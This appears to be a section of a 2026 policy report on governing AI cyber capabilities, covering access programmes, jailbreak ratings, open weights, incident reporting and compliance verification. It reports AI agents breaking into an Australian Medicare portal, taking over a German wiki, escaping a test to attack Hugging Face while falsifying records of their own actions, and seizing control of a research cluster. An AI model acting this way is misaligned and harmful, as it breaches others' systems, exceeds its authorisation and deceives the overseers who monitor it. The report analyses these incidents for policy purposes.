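Anthropic released Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a tightly controlled consortium, and argued that a slower approach was needed to restrain an arms race with hackers. Gold (2026), in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*, contrasts this with OpenAI's decision to give vetted government bodies access, from federal agencies to local offices. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said cyber defence should not be reserved for "the biggest fanciest companies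 that can afford to pay for it".

Both companies restrict access to their most permissive cyber models, so the difference between them is smaller than it appears. A small consortium is easier to supervise but leaves out most of the hospitals and town councils that need help. A large programme reaches more of them but also creates more accounts that criminals could steal or misuse.

OpenAI has also tried to reach smaller organisations through funding. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) announced a $1 billion commitment to subsidised access, training and technical support for people who protect essential services. Many small hospitals and water utilities can't operate such models themselves, so OpenAI also plans to work through outside security firms. TechInformed points out that this shifts more of the risk of oversight onto those firms. A criminal who broke into one might gain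 access to a powerful model and to the networks of the firm's customers.

There is some evidence that defenders benefit from access to frontier models. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* cites a November report by ENISA, the EU's cyber agency, and CERT-EU on a review of 27 software projects using several frontier models, including OpenAI's. The software's maintainers assessed 88 potential flaws and confirmed 95% as genuine. Poland's national cyber response team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in widely used router software, and the manufacturer fixed them. Neither case measures how much misuse the identity checks prevent.

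### Deciding who counts as a defender

At present, each company decides who gets access to its cyber programs. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies* lists the groups OpenAI wants to include, from cloud providers and security companies to school districts and municipalities, and notes that the company's plan refers to the "US and its allies". The foreign users OpenAI has named since then include NATO, ENISA, the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland, and Ukraine's digital ministry. A hospital in Nairobi has much the same need to find its security flaws as one in Warsaw, but it has no obvious way to get the same access.

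Baker told CNN that OpenAI did not believe it should be the "sole determinants of who gets access to our tools". Governments could make part of this decision by certifying defenders in their own countries and recognising one another's certificates. But a government could certify its own hackers. Many agencies do both defensive and offensive work, and even Britain's NCSC is part of an intelligence agency. An agreement that included both the United States and China would have to address this risk openly.

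Defensive work may be easier to define than a defender. Approved users could be required to show that they own the system they are testing or have the owner's permission, and developers could keep records for a later check. This would work well for a hospital but less well for independent researchers, because they often look for flaws in widely used software without being asked.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published on 21 October, calls on governments to require four groups to secure the systems they control: frontier developers, inference providers (services that host and run models), organisations that offer AI products to the public, and users. It also asks governments to help modernise cyber defences, strengthen public institutions and deal with old problems such as insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance. The company thinks there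 is a "defender's window", a period in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last.

The proposal would benefit OpenAI commercially, since it sells tools for defenders, and duties on hosts and users would put part of the burden on others. But there are also practical reasons to share the burden, since a developer can't repair a hospital's old servers, and a company that hosts someone else's model may be the only one able to see how people misuse it. The proposal also goes beyond trusted access by asking for legal duties on developers. A common rule would still need to define which of the four groups is responsible when an attack passes through all of them.

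### Rating the failures

No filter works every time, and some jailbreaks are much more serious than others. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a common scale for rating those that concern cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares it to CVSS, the standard system for rating the severity of software flaws. Raters score four components from 0 to 3:

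| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Offers nothing beyond existing models and tools | Gives abilities close to those of a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs constant guidance from an expert | Lets a novice automate a task with little effort |
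| Ease of discovery | Takes great expense, special access or special equipment to find | Anyone can look it up |

The first two components measure severity, and the last two measure likelihood. Raters combine them into an overall grade from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how far the other scores can move the grade. A jailbreak that anyone can find and use may therefore rate low if it only helps attackers do what they could already do.

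A shared scale could have helped in June, when the US government and Anthropic disagreed about a jailbreak of Fable 5. If Anthropic's account was right, the capability gain was small. The government could still have disagreed, but it could have said which score it disputed and why.

But the scale shares a weakness with Meta's capability thresholds. Its baseline moves, so the same jailbreak would score lower each year as other models improve. A moving baseline helps a security team decide what to repair first, but it would make the score a poor trigger for a legal duty. A regulator could avoid this problem by recording the absolute ability that a jailbreak unlocks alongside the Forum's score.

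The Forum wrote the scale, and its members include the companies whose failures would be rated. Anthropic had proposed a very similar scale in July. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then, so governments and outside researchers can still ask for changes.

### Shutting a model down

When other safeguards fail, a developer can stop a training run, close an account, disconnect a tool or withdraw the whole model. Anthropic withdrew two models in June, and cyber defenders lost access along with all other users. A good rule would call for developers to be able to take each of the smaller steps separately, so that they can respond without cutting off every user, including hospitals.

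Shutdown controls also have to be somewhere the model can't reach. An agent that took administrator control of a research cluster, as OpenAI's did in July, might be able to interfere with a shutdown system running on the same cluster. Developers could test for this by including the shutdown controls in the exercises where models try to escape. These controls would not help with a copy on someone else's computer, whether a thief took the weights or the developer published them.

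### Open-weight models

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, measures how quickly strong cyber abilities reach models that anyone can download. It compares open and closed models on 70 short cyber tasks and on attacks against several simulated networks. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

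AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it is based on fewer tests. AISI also made no special effort to maximise the open models' performance, so they may be slightly closer to the frontier than estimated. The open models were also cheaper. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, cost $0.28 on tasks that both solved every time. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make about 45 times as many attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

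The same lag would have put an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview on the internet between August and November 2026. But AISI warned that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jump that closed models made in April. A joint test in July gave some reason to doubt that they will. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, performed significantly below the newest frontier models. It did better than GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder, and its safeguards did not block offensive cyber work.

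A developer can meet few of the six duties after releasing a model's weights. It can isolate and monitor the model during training and test it before release, but afterwards it has no more control over private copies than over a stolen model. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests helps little because, according to AISI, people who have the weights can often easily undo that training. In AISI's tests, safeguards were barely an obstacle.

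Openness has advantages, however. AISI notes that organisations can run an open model privately without sending data to its developer, adapt it to their own work, and pay only for the computation. Researchers also need access to weights for some safety research, including AISI's own. Nobody can take the model away, which may be the most persuasive argument for a country that lost access to two American models overnight in June. If a common rule ignored this advantage, such countries would have to accept more dependence in return for more safety.

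Another argument for openness is that one more release adds little danger if a comparable model is already available. This is convincing for a model that matches existing ones, but not for the first open model to reach a new level of ability, and each release makes the next one easier to justify. Defenders of openness can also point out that restrictions bind only the developers who obey them. Jeff Crume, an engineer at IBM, similarly said in the company's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats?* that some developers will add guardrails and others won't, though he thought the effort was still worthwhile. The same article describes GLM-5.2 as on par with Anthropic's Mythos on benchmarks, which AISI's tests contradict.

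A ban on open weights would be hard to justify for most models and hard to enforce. A narrower rule could require independent cyber tests before a developer publishes the weights of a model above an agreed capability threshold. It could also require a stronger case for release than for a closed model, because publishing weights cannot be reversed. If the model were more capable than any that attackers could already download, the developer could first offer it through a monitored service for several months while defenders used it to find and fix flaws. Rules could also make companies that host open models monitor their customers, as OpenAI's proposal for inference providers might allow, but this would miss anyone with enough hardware to run a model privately.

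Chinese companies developed all three of the open models that AISI tested or examined with its American counterpart. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 under its earlier name, Zhipu.ai, so at least one of these companies has accepted in principle that some models may be too dangerous to release. But a rule made only by the United States and its allies would not bind any of them. It could also leave defenders in those countries with fewer open models while attackers downloaded the Chinese ones.

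## Reporting incidents and warning other countries

When an AI agent breaks into someone's computers, the victim may not notice, and the developer may be the only one who can tell them. In the Call for Control, leaders asked governments to share reports of serious incidents, and the signatories of the Paris Call agreed to strengthen early warning. Neither group specified what a developer must report, how soon or to whom. In 2026, OpenAI took 84 days to tell an Australian government agency that one of its agents had broken into the agency's website.

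### The Medicare breach

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from Australia's health statistics institute, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. ACS's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament, reports that the agent made the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without a password. It read parts of internal files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

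The breach took place on 18 June in the United States, which was early on 19 June in Australia.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent opens non-public files | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach, after reviewing old training and test runs | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 84 |
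| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, tells the Australian Signals Directorate (the national cyber intelligence agency) and takes the portal offline | 89 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute find out | 93 |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach in New York | 97 |

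OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, since the review covered billions of runs, but the company could have told the agency about the suspected flaw while it was still checking. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the breach and conceded that it should have handled its response better. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that the response was "not good enough" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

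The government was slow too. Services Australia had a security operations centre staffed around the clock, but OpenAI wrote to a mailbox for tips from the public. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, admitted that staff checked the mailbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's own systems also failed to detect the intrusion, and that Albanese wanted investigators to explain why.

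### What a 72-hour deadline would have changed

In a report launched in Geneva in July, the Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, proposed requiring serious AI safety incidents to be reported within about 72 hours. The group also recommended testing before release and using 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ training operations as an international reference point for extra safety measures, according to Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report*.

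If a 72-hour reporting period had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The agency would have heard after 58 days instead of 84. Earlier notice would have mattered because the flaw was still there, and anyone else who found it could have used it. If the agency had then worked at the same pace as in September, it would have taken the portal offline around 20 August.

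But a reporting deadline that starts at discovery would not shorten the 55 days before OpenAI had documented the breach. To do that, a rule would need to require monitoring or regular checks of what agents with internet access have done. The deadline also would not have made Services Australia read its email sooner, and 15 August was a Saturday.

Existing rules set different deadlines. The last column applies each one to the Medicare breach, assuming that the rule covered it and that OpenAI discovered it on 12 August.

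| Rule | Deadline for a first report | When the clock starts | Due date for Medicare |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | 17 August |
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident | 27 August |
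| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred | 15 August or later |
| Strategic Foresight Group's proposal | About 72 hours | Discovery (assumed) | 15 August |

New York's deadline is much shorter than California's, but it could start later, which would offset some of the difference. A company still "validating and investigating the facts" could argue that the deadline has not started because it has not yet determined anything.

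Cybersecurity law has a fairly good way of getting organisations to report incidents before they fully understand them. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, which covers essential services such as energy and health care, an organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. The early warning can be short and partly wrong. The EU's code for AI developers also separates the initial report from later updates.

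### What counts as an incident

Even a short deadline is no use if the incident falls outside the definition. California's definition of a "critical safety incident" covers four things:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
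- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

The Medicare breach seems to fit none of these. Nobody was hurt, and the agent got around the portal's defences, not OpenAI's monitoring. New York's amended law closely follows California's, so its 72-hour deadline would probably not have applied either. The attack on Hugging Face comes closer to the fourth item because some of the agents falsified records of their own actions, but a lawyer could dispute how much this added to catastrophic risk.

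The EU's code fits better because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches. However, Services Australia first rated the impact as low and Albanese called the hack minor, so OpenAI could have argued that this breach was not serious. It is also not settled how far the AI Act covers models that a company uses only internally.

A proposal by two people who co-led discussions on safe AI at the UN's Global Dialogue in July has a similar gap. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, call for monitoring and reporting of incidents that arise "after deployment". A rule with that wording would miss the Medicare agent, which was an internal model that OpenAI was evaluating, as well as the attack on Hugging Face.

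Developers who define what counts as an incident can leave out whatever they would rather not discuss. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki. OpenAI officials knew and decided not to disclose it, according to a Reuters report cited in The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. The company later said that it had not considered the takeover a security incident and that the takeover resembled behaviour it had already reported.

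Australia, by contrast, may require too many reports. On 10 November, Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review of the Medicare breach. One of them, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), covers reporting of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents" and other matters. This would cover the Medicare breach, but "misaligned behaviour" could be read very broadly. OpenAI uses the term for any behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, including hiding a mistake from a user. If such behaviour occurred in one of every ten million runs, a billion runs would still produce 100 reports.

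A narrower test would be whether a model gained access to someone else's system without permission. Developers would have to report every such case quickly, whatever the damage and whether or not they had released the model. To keep the urgent reports few enough to read, they could put near misses, such as a model that escapes its sandbox but doesn't access anyone else's computers, into a regular summary.

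### Who has to report

The duty to report should fall first on the developer, at least while it is running the model itself, because it has the records of what the model did. A victim can usually report only that something broke in, but that helps too. Hugging Face announced that it had been broken into before OpenAI had noticed that its own agents were involved. An office that received reports from both companies could have connected them.

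When customers run a model through another company's service or download its weights, the developer may not know about an incident. The company hosting the model would be better placed to report it, but if the copy runs on a private machine, the victim may be the only one who can.

Australia wants its rules to cover frontier AI companies operating in the country, according to *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), an article by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman. The government has proposed national standards that would require these companies to report incidents promptly, and a new regulator to enforce them. The recommendation itself is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with a time limit, though CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that companies would have to report immediately when their models go rogue.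 EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published review creates no new duty. The government still has to choose a deadline and pass a law, which ACS expects it to introduce in 2027.

### Reports to a regulator and warnings to a victim

A report to the developer's own regulator helps officials work out whether the company broke a rule, whether it has to change anything, and whether other companies have had the same problem. They need to know which model was involved, what it was doing and why the safeguards failed, and much of this takes time to establish.

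A warning helps the victim limit the damage. The attacked system's operators need to know within hours which flaw the agent used, when it got in and what it touched, so they can close the flaw and search their records. A theory about the model's training is of little use to them at that stage.

Under California's law, developers report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which may pass the reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. The law has no procedure for warning a foreign country. OpenAI could have filed a complete report with the state on time while the flaw in Canberra's portal remained unfixed.

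In the Medicare case, OpenAI did contact Services Australia directly, but its email described a "security vulnerability". Outside researchers often send such messages when they find a flaw, so the agency handled it much like any other tip and first checked whether the flaw was real. But OpenAI's agent had already used the flaw, so the agency also had an intrusion to investigate. A standard form with the intrusion in its first line might have saved several days.

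Computer emergency response teams offer a model for getting such warnings to the right people. Carnegie Mellon University set up the first one in 1988, after a self-copying program called the Morris worm spread across the early internet and administrators struggled to coordinate a response. Most countries now have a national team. These teams know their counterparts abroad and exchange technical details without waiting for diplomats to agree on a text. NIS2 builds on this arrangement. When a significant incident affects several EU countries, the team or authority that receives the report must, where appropriate, inform the other affected countries without undue delay.

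An international AI rule could use the same teams. The developer would warn the affected country's national team and the system's owner at the same time, and report separately to its home regulator. UN members have had a directory of technical and diplomatic contacts for cyber incidents since 2024. Using the existing teams and directory would be quicker than building a new institution, and would serve many countries outside the incident channel that the United States and China announced in September. Tan Kiat How, a Singaporean minister, has argued for agreements on incident reporting and for communication channels that stay open "even when competition is intense", according to The Straits Times' *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026).

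AI safety institutes would still have a role, because a response team knows how to close a flaw but may not be able to tell whether an agent misunderstood its instructions or ignored them. The Australian AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email, when the minister's office asked whether anyone had told it.

### Publishing without giving away the flaw

One objection to reporting is that it can help attackers. A detailed account of how an agent broke into a government website would also show attackers how to repeat it. Confidential reports can leak, and a regulator that stored many of them would be an attractive target for hackers.

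Security researchers have dealt with this problem for decades through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, gives it time to prepare a fix and then publishes the flaw. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. The waiting period protects users from early publication, and the deadline stops a company from keeping the flaw secret indefinitely.

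Most of this would apply to AI incidents. The victim needs the technical details at once. The regulator usually doesn't need the exact commands, and other countries may need only a warning that a certain kind of system is exposed. The public can read the full account once the flaw is fixed. In Australia, the agency took the portal offline eight days before Albanese announced the breach, so the announcement did not expose the portal to further attacks.

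The victim shouldn't have a veto over publication, though. The agency's chief information security officer planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything "without mutual agreement". He had good security reasons, but the messages also show staff in the minister's office worrying about news coverage. A government could use such an agreement to hide its own poor security. A fixed publication date, extended only while a flaw remained unfixed, would make this harder.

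OpenAI adopted its own timetable on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. It aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. More complex cases, including those in which OpenAI may have to notify an outside party, go on a "slow track" with no fixed timetable. This is sensible, since the outside party may need to fix something first, but it leaves the incidents that harm other people with the least definite deadline. OpenAI published six incidents with the framework, six days after emailing Services Australia, but did not include the Medicare breach.

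Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI, like OpenAI, have reported similar incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

### Liability

A company may also keep quiet because a report could be used against it. This fear could grow in Australia, where officials are considering a new offence of failing to prevent an AI model from causing harm. If a developer promptly reported a breach, prosecutors might use the report as evidence against it.

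The Australian parliamentary committee on AI recommends protecting information that companies must report about possible unauthorised activity. Piper Alderman explains that regulators could not use that information to impose penalties, but could still investigate independently and penalise the company based on what they found. This avoids the flaw in full immunity, which would let a reckless developer escape punishment simply by reporting first. However, a company might argue in court that the regulator would never have known where to look without its report.

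Protection should also depend on how quickly a company reports. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the government expects to give some protection to companies that report in time. This would give developers a reason to report before they finish investigating. The Medicare breach is unlikely to have serious legal consequences for OpenAI. Australian police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

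### Governments that prefer silence

Governments are harder to persuade than companies to disclose software flaws. Intelligence agencies use unpatched flaws to break into foreign computers, so an agency that learns of a new one may want to keep it secret. The United States has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or retain it. The WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across Britain in 2017, used a tool widely attributed to the US National Security Agency. Since 2021 China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours, and critics fear that this gives its intelligence services early knowledge of the flaws.

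An incident report describing a newly discovered flaw would be useful to the government that received it, and that government might not pass it on. It would help if developers warned victims directly, which does not depend on the home government's goodwill, and left exploit details out of their reports to regulators. But a government could cite national security and order a developer to say nothing, much as the United States ordered Anthropic in June to cut off foreign users. An agreement could limit how long such an order lasts, though a state that took its intelligence work seriously would probably insist on exceptions.

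### Whistleblowers

Employees can report what their company or government would rather hide. At OpenAI, any employee can flag a possible incident, but senior safety staff decide whether to investigate it further. This process is useful when managers want to know about a problem, but it would not have helped anyone who thought the company was wrong to keep the German wiki secret.

California's law protects certain employees of frontier developers, mainly those responsible for managing the most serious risks, if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the state's attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The governments that signed the Paris Call plan to open their own confidential channels.

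None of this clearly covers an employee in San Francisco who learned in August that a government website in Australia had an open flaw. The breach was not catastrophic, and California's law does not protect disclosures to the Australian government. An international agreement could close this gap by protecting employees who confidentially warn an affected country's response team, provided they disclose only what the team needs to secure its systems.

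## Checking that developers and states comply

Checking compliance takes four steps: a developer or state declares what it has done, it supplies evidence, inspectors test that evidence, and someone judges whether it is good enough. Today the process mostly stops at the declaration. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the rules in April and found that regulators relied on compute figures that developers reported themselves, and that none had an independent technical way to confirm them.

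Suppose a rule covers training runs above 10²⁶ operations. A developer declares that it used 32,000 chips for 60 days, each delivering 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That comes to 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so the rule wouldn't apply. But if the chips trained for 100 days, the total was 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the rule does apply.

The electricity bill would help expose the lie. A data centre with 32,000 such chips draws roughly 32 megawatts, so it would use about 46 gigawatt-hours in 60 days and 77 in 100. But the developer could say the chips spent the other 40 days serving customers, so inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against a developer trying to disguise training.

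Inspectors could also require the developer to save copies of the model during training, then repeat randomly chosen stretches of the training to see whether they get the same result. If 5% of the stretches were false, repeating 60 would give a 95% chance of including at least one false one. This works only if a repeat reliably exposes a false record, and it can't reveal a stretch that the developer left out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that the IAEA's nuclear inspectors check whether a declaration is complete as well as correct. Completeness is usually harder to establish because inspectors have to look for things that nobody has shown them.

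### Evaluators and auditors inside companies

An evaluator working inside a company can see how well the company isolates its tests, how it uses unreleased models and whether staff act on alerts. An evaluator inside OpenAI in June might have asked why testing continued after a warning.

METR has come closest to this arrangement. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than in earlier projects. METR concluded on 19 May that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments" that run without permission, but could not make them very robust. METR had identified the right kind of danger, but seven weeks later OpenAI's agents escaped their test and went on to attack Hugging Face.

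METR says the process had no established template. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists a further exercise, from August to October. The arrangement is still a series of pilots and depends on companies inviting the evaluators in. Companies have also supplied METR with access and tokens. In 2025, METR evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement, which allows an evaluator to test a model but not to see how its developer works.

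A US proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would put independent examiners inside developers, modelled on federal oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. It also cites the Pentagon's practice of stationing staff in weapons factories. Permanent examiners could notice problems that visiting inspectors would miss, but they might grow too close to the company. They would also learn about unreleased models and security gaps, which would make them attractive targets for spies.

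Placing examiners at AI developers would work better within one country than between rivals. An American examiner at OpenAI could reassure the US government, but the Chinese government would have little reason to trust the examiner's report, and OpenAI would be very unlikely to admit a Chinese examiner. An international body could appoint mixed teams, though each government would probably want to screen the members.

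Audits are less intrusive because auditors visit briefly and look mainly at records, staff and procedures. Auditors can detect a skipped test or an unapproved release if the records haven't been falsified. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four levels of assurance for audits, and recommend the lowest as a baseline and the next as a near-term goal. The top level includes short-notice inspections, destructive tests of hardware samples and continuous monitoring designed to catch deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues don't think the highest levels are feasible yet, but rival states would need them.

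Software could make the records harder to fake by signing them during training. *AIBoMGen* (2026) demonstrates a platform that does this, but the platform supports only pre-approved classification and regression tasks, which are far simpler than training a frontier model.

### Counting chips and data centres

Chips are easier to check than software because they are physical objects and few companies can make them. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also notes that computing power is measurable and that few companies have much of it. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory those chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could therefore watch a few factories and track new chips from there.

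*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how companies might document each transfer of chips and components while inspectors visit factories, interview staff and audit inventories. The records would reveal suppliers and production volumes, but not how anyone trains a model.

Inspectors could check a chip's location by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers to do this would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method still needs some engineering, and a determined cheat might relay the signals.

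*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates video inspections of data centres as relatively established, along with live walkthroughs in which the auditor directs the camera. Audits of how much capacity cloud companies provide to each customer are newer. The paper suggests using export controls to test verification methods for later AI agreements. That makes technical sense, but China may distrust a system that the United States first used to deny it chips.

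Chips already in use are a bigger problem. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't always reveal where it is.

### How large a training run has to be before others can see it

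The number of chips needed for a training run is its total number of operations divided by the work one chip can do in the available time. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so a run of 10²⁶ operations needs

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips.

The assumed speed is about 40% of an Nvidia H100's peak. The table applies the same calculation to smaller runs and adds what *How to Catch a GPU* reports about satellite detection. The power figures assume one kilowatt per chip.

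| Training run | Chips for 90 days | Power | View from a satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 32,000 | 32 MW | Large, distinctive cooling equipment |
| 10²⁵ operations | 3,200 | 3.2 MW | Below the size at which detection is reliable |
| 10²⁴ operations | 320 | 320 kW | Cooling much like that of an ordinary commercial building |
| 10²³ operations | 32 | 32 kW | Nothing distinctive |

Detection of data centres becomes unreliable below about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100 chips. One image classifier found every data centre in its sample above that size and none below it. This is a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better, but a facility with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

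A developer could avoid building a large data centre by training for longer. With 10,000 chips, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 290 days, which might be tolerable. With 1,000 chips it would take almost eight years. The developer could also divide the work among several sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents, over ordinary internet connections. Frontier models are much larger, but if the technique improves, counting large data centres will become a less reliable way to check compliance.

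A run of 10²³ operations could be enough to train an existing model further in cyberattacks, though the amount needed depends on the model and the task. The strictest draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would prohibit further training above that level and monitor clusters with the capacity of 16 or more H100s. Those rules would cover the 32 chips in the table, but the chips could be hard to find because they would fit in four standard servers and make up about 0.003% of the million chips that may be unaccounted for.

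A cloud company could notice a customer renting 32 chips, but many legitimate customers do the same. Checking later training is hard even when a company declares it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) explains that attacking a finished model in tests can't show whether its developer followed the agreed training procedure. Another method, planting hidden markers in the training data and looking for their effects, detects only a company that skipped the training altogether.

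*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers a developer that does forbidden research in a small secret data centre and then uses the results in a large, declared one. Inspectors could look for unfamiliar methods in the large training run, which they could not do if all the training took place in secret.

A common rule can therefore rely on chip counts for the largest training runs, at least for now. For small training runs for cyber capabilities, it would have to depend more on protecting weights and testing models before anyone publishes them.

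### What national intelligence adds

Inspectors visit the sites a state declares. Governments would need satellites, intercepted communications, informants and whistleblowers to find undeclared sites. Satellites can observe a country without its permission, but drones need access to its airspace, and getting electricity records usually requires a utility's help. These methods already work well for finding large, undisguised data centres. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, a state that actively hides its facilities might be able to keep clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips secret.

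Intelligence is also hard to use as evidence. A government that reveals how it found a secret data centre may lose the source, but if it reveals nothing, other countries have to take its word. Most countries would depend on the larger powers for information. An international body could reduce this problem by accepting confidential tips and then asking to inspect the site.

In their 1972 agreement on strategic missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's surveillance or deliberately hide weapons from it. An AI agreement could follow this precedent by forbidding states to disguise the cooling or power supply of a large data centre. The disguise would then be a violation even if nobody could prove what the chips inside were doing.

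### Hardware that can report what it ran

Some chips can run software in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the machine's owner can't easily alter. With remote attestation, the chip sends signed evidence of which program it is running, so an inspector elsewhere can check that nobody has modified the program. Phones already use such areas to protect fingerprints and cryptographic keys, according to *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026).

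In principle, a developer could use this to prove how much computation it used in a training run, or that it ran a required safety test, without handing over the model. The H100 has the basic technology. But when Ansari reviewed it, the existing systems for AI chips did not yet work across the large groups of chips that frontier training requires. Researchers have also repeatedly found ways around the protections in ordinary processors.

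Inspectors may be able to check models in use sooner. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari estimates that companies could meet a legal requirement for attested inference within two or three years by adapting existing cloud technology. Inspectors could then confirm that customers were using the model that had passed its tests.

Meters that count a chip's operations would be more useful for enforcing compute thresholds. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and they have little protection against tampering by the chip's owner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that secure mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Even on the fastest schedule, they would not be in wide use until 2032. If the G20 agreed on the Manchester Compact in November 2027, inspectors would have to begin with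 site visits, cameras and electricity records.

Rival states may never trust the same chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) therefore proposes that inspectors record fingerprints of all data entering and leaving a cluster, which could help them later check what the developer declared. Inspectors could not use the fingerprints to establish whether the work was allowed or to find an undeclared cluster.

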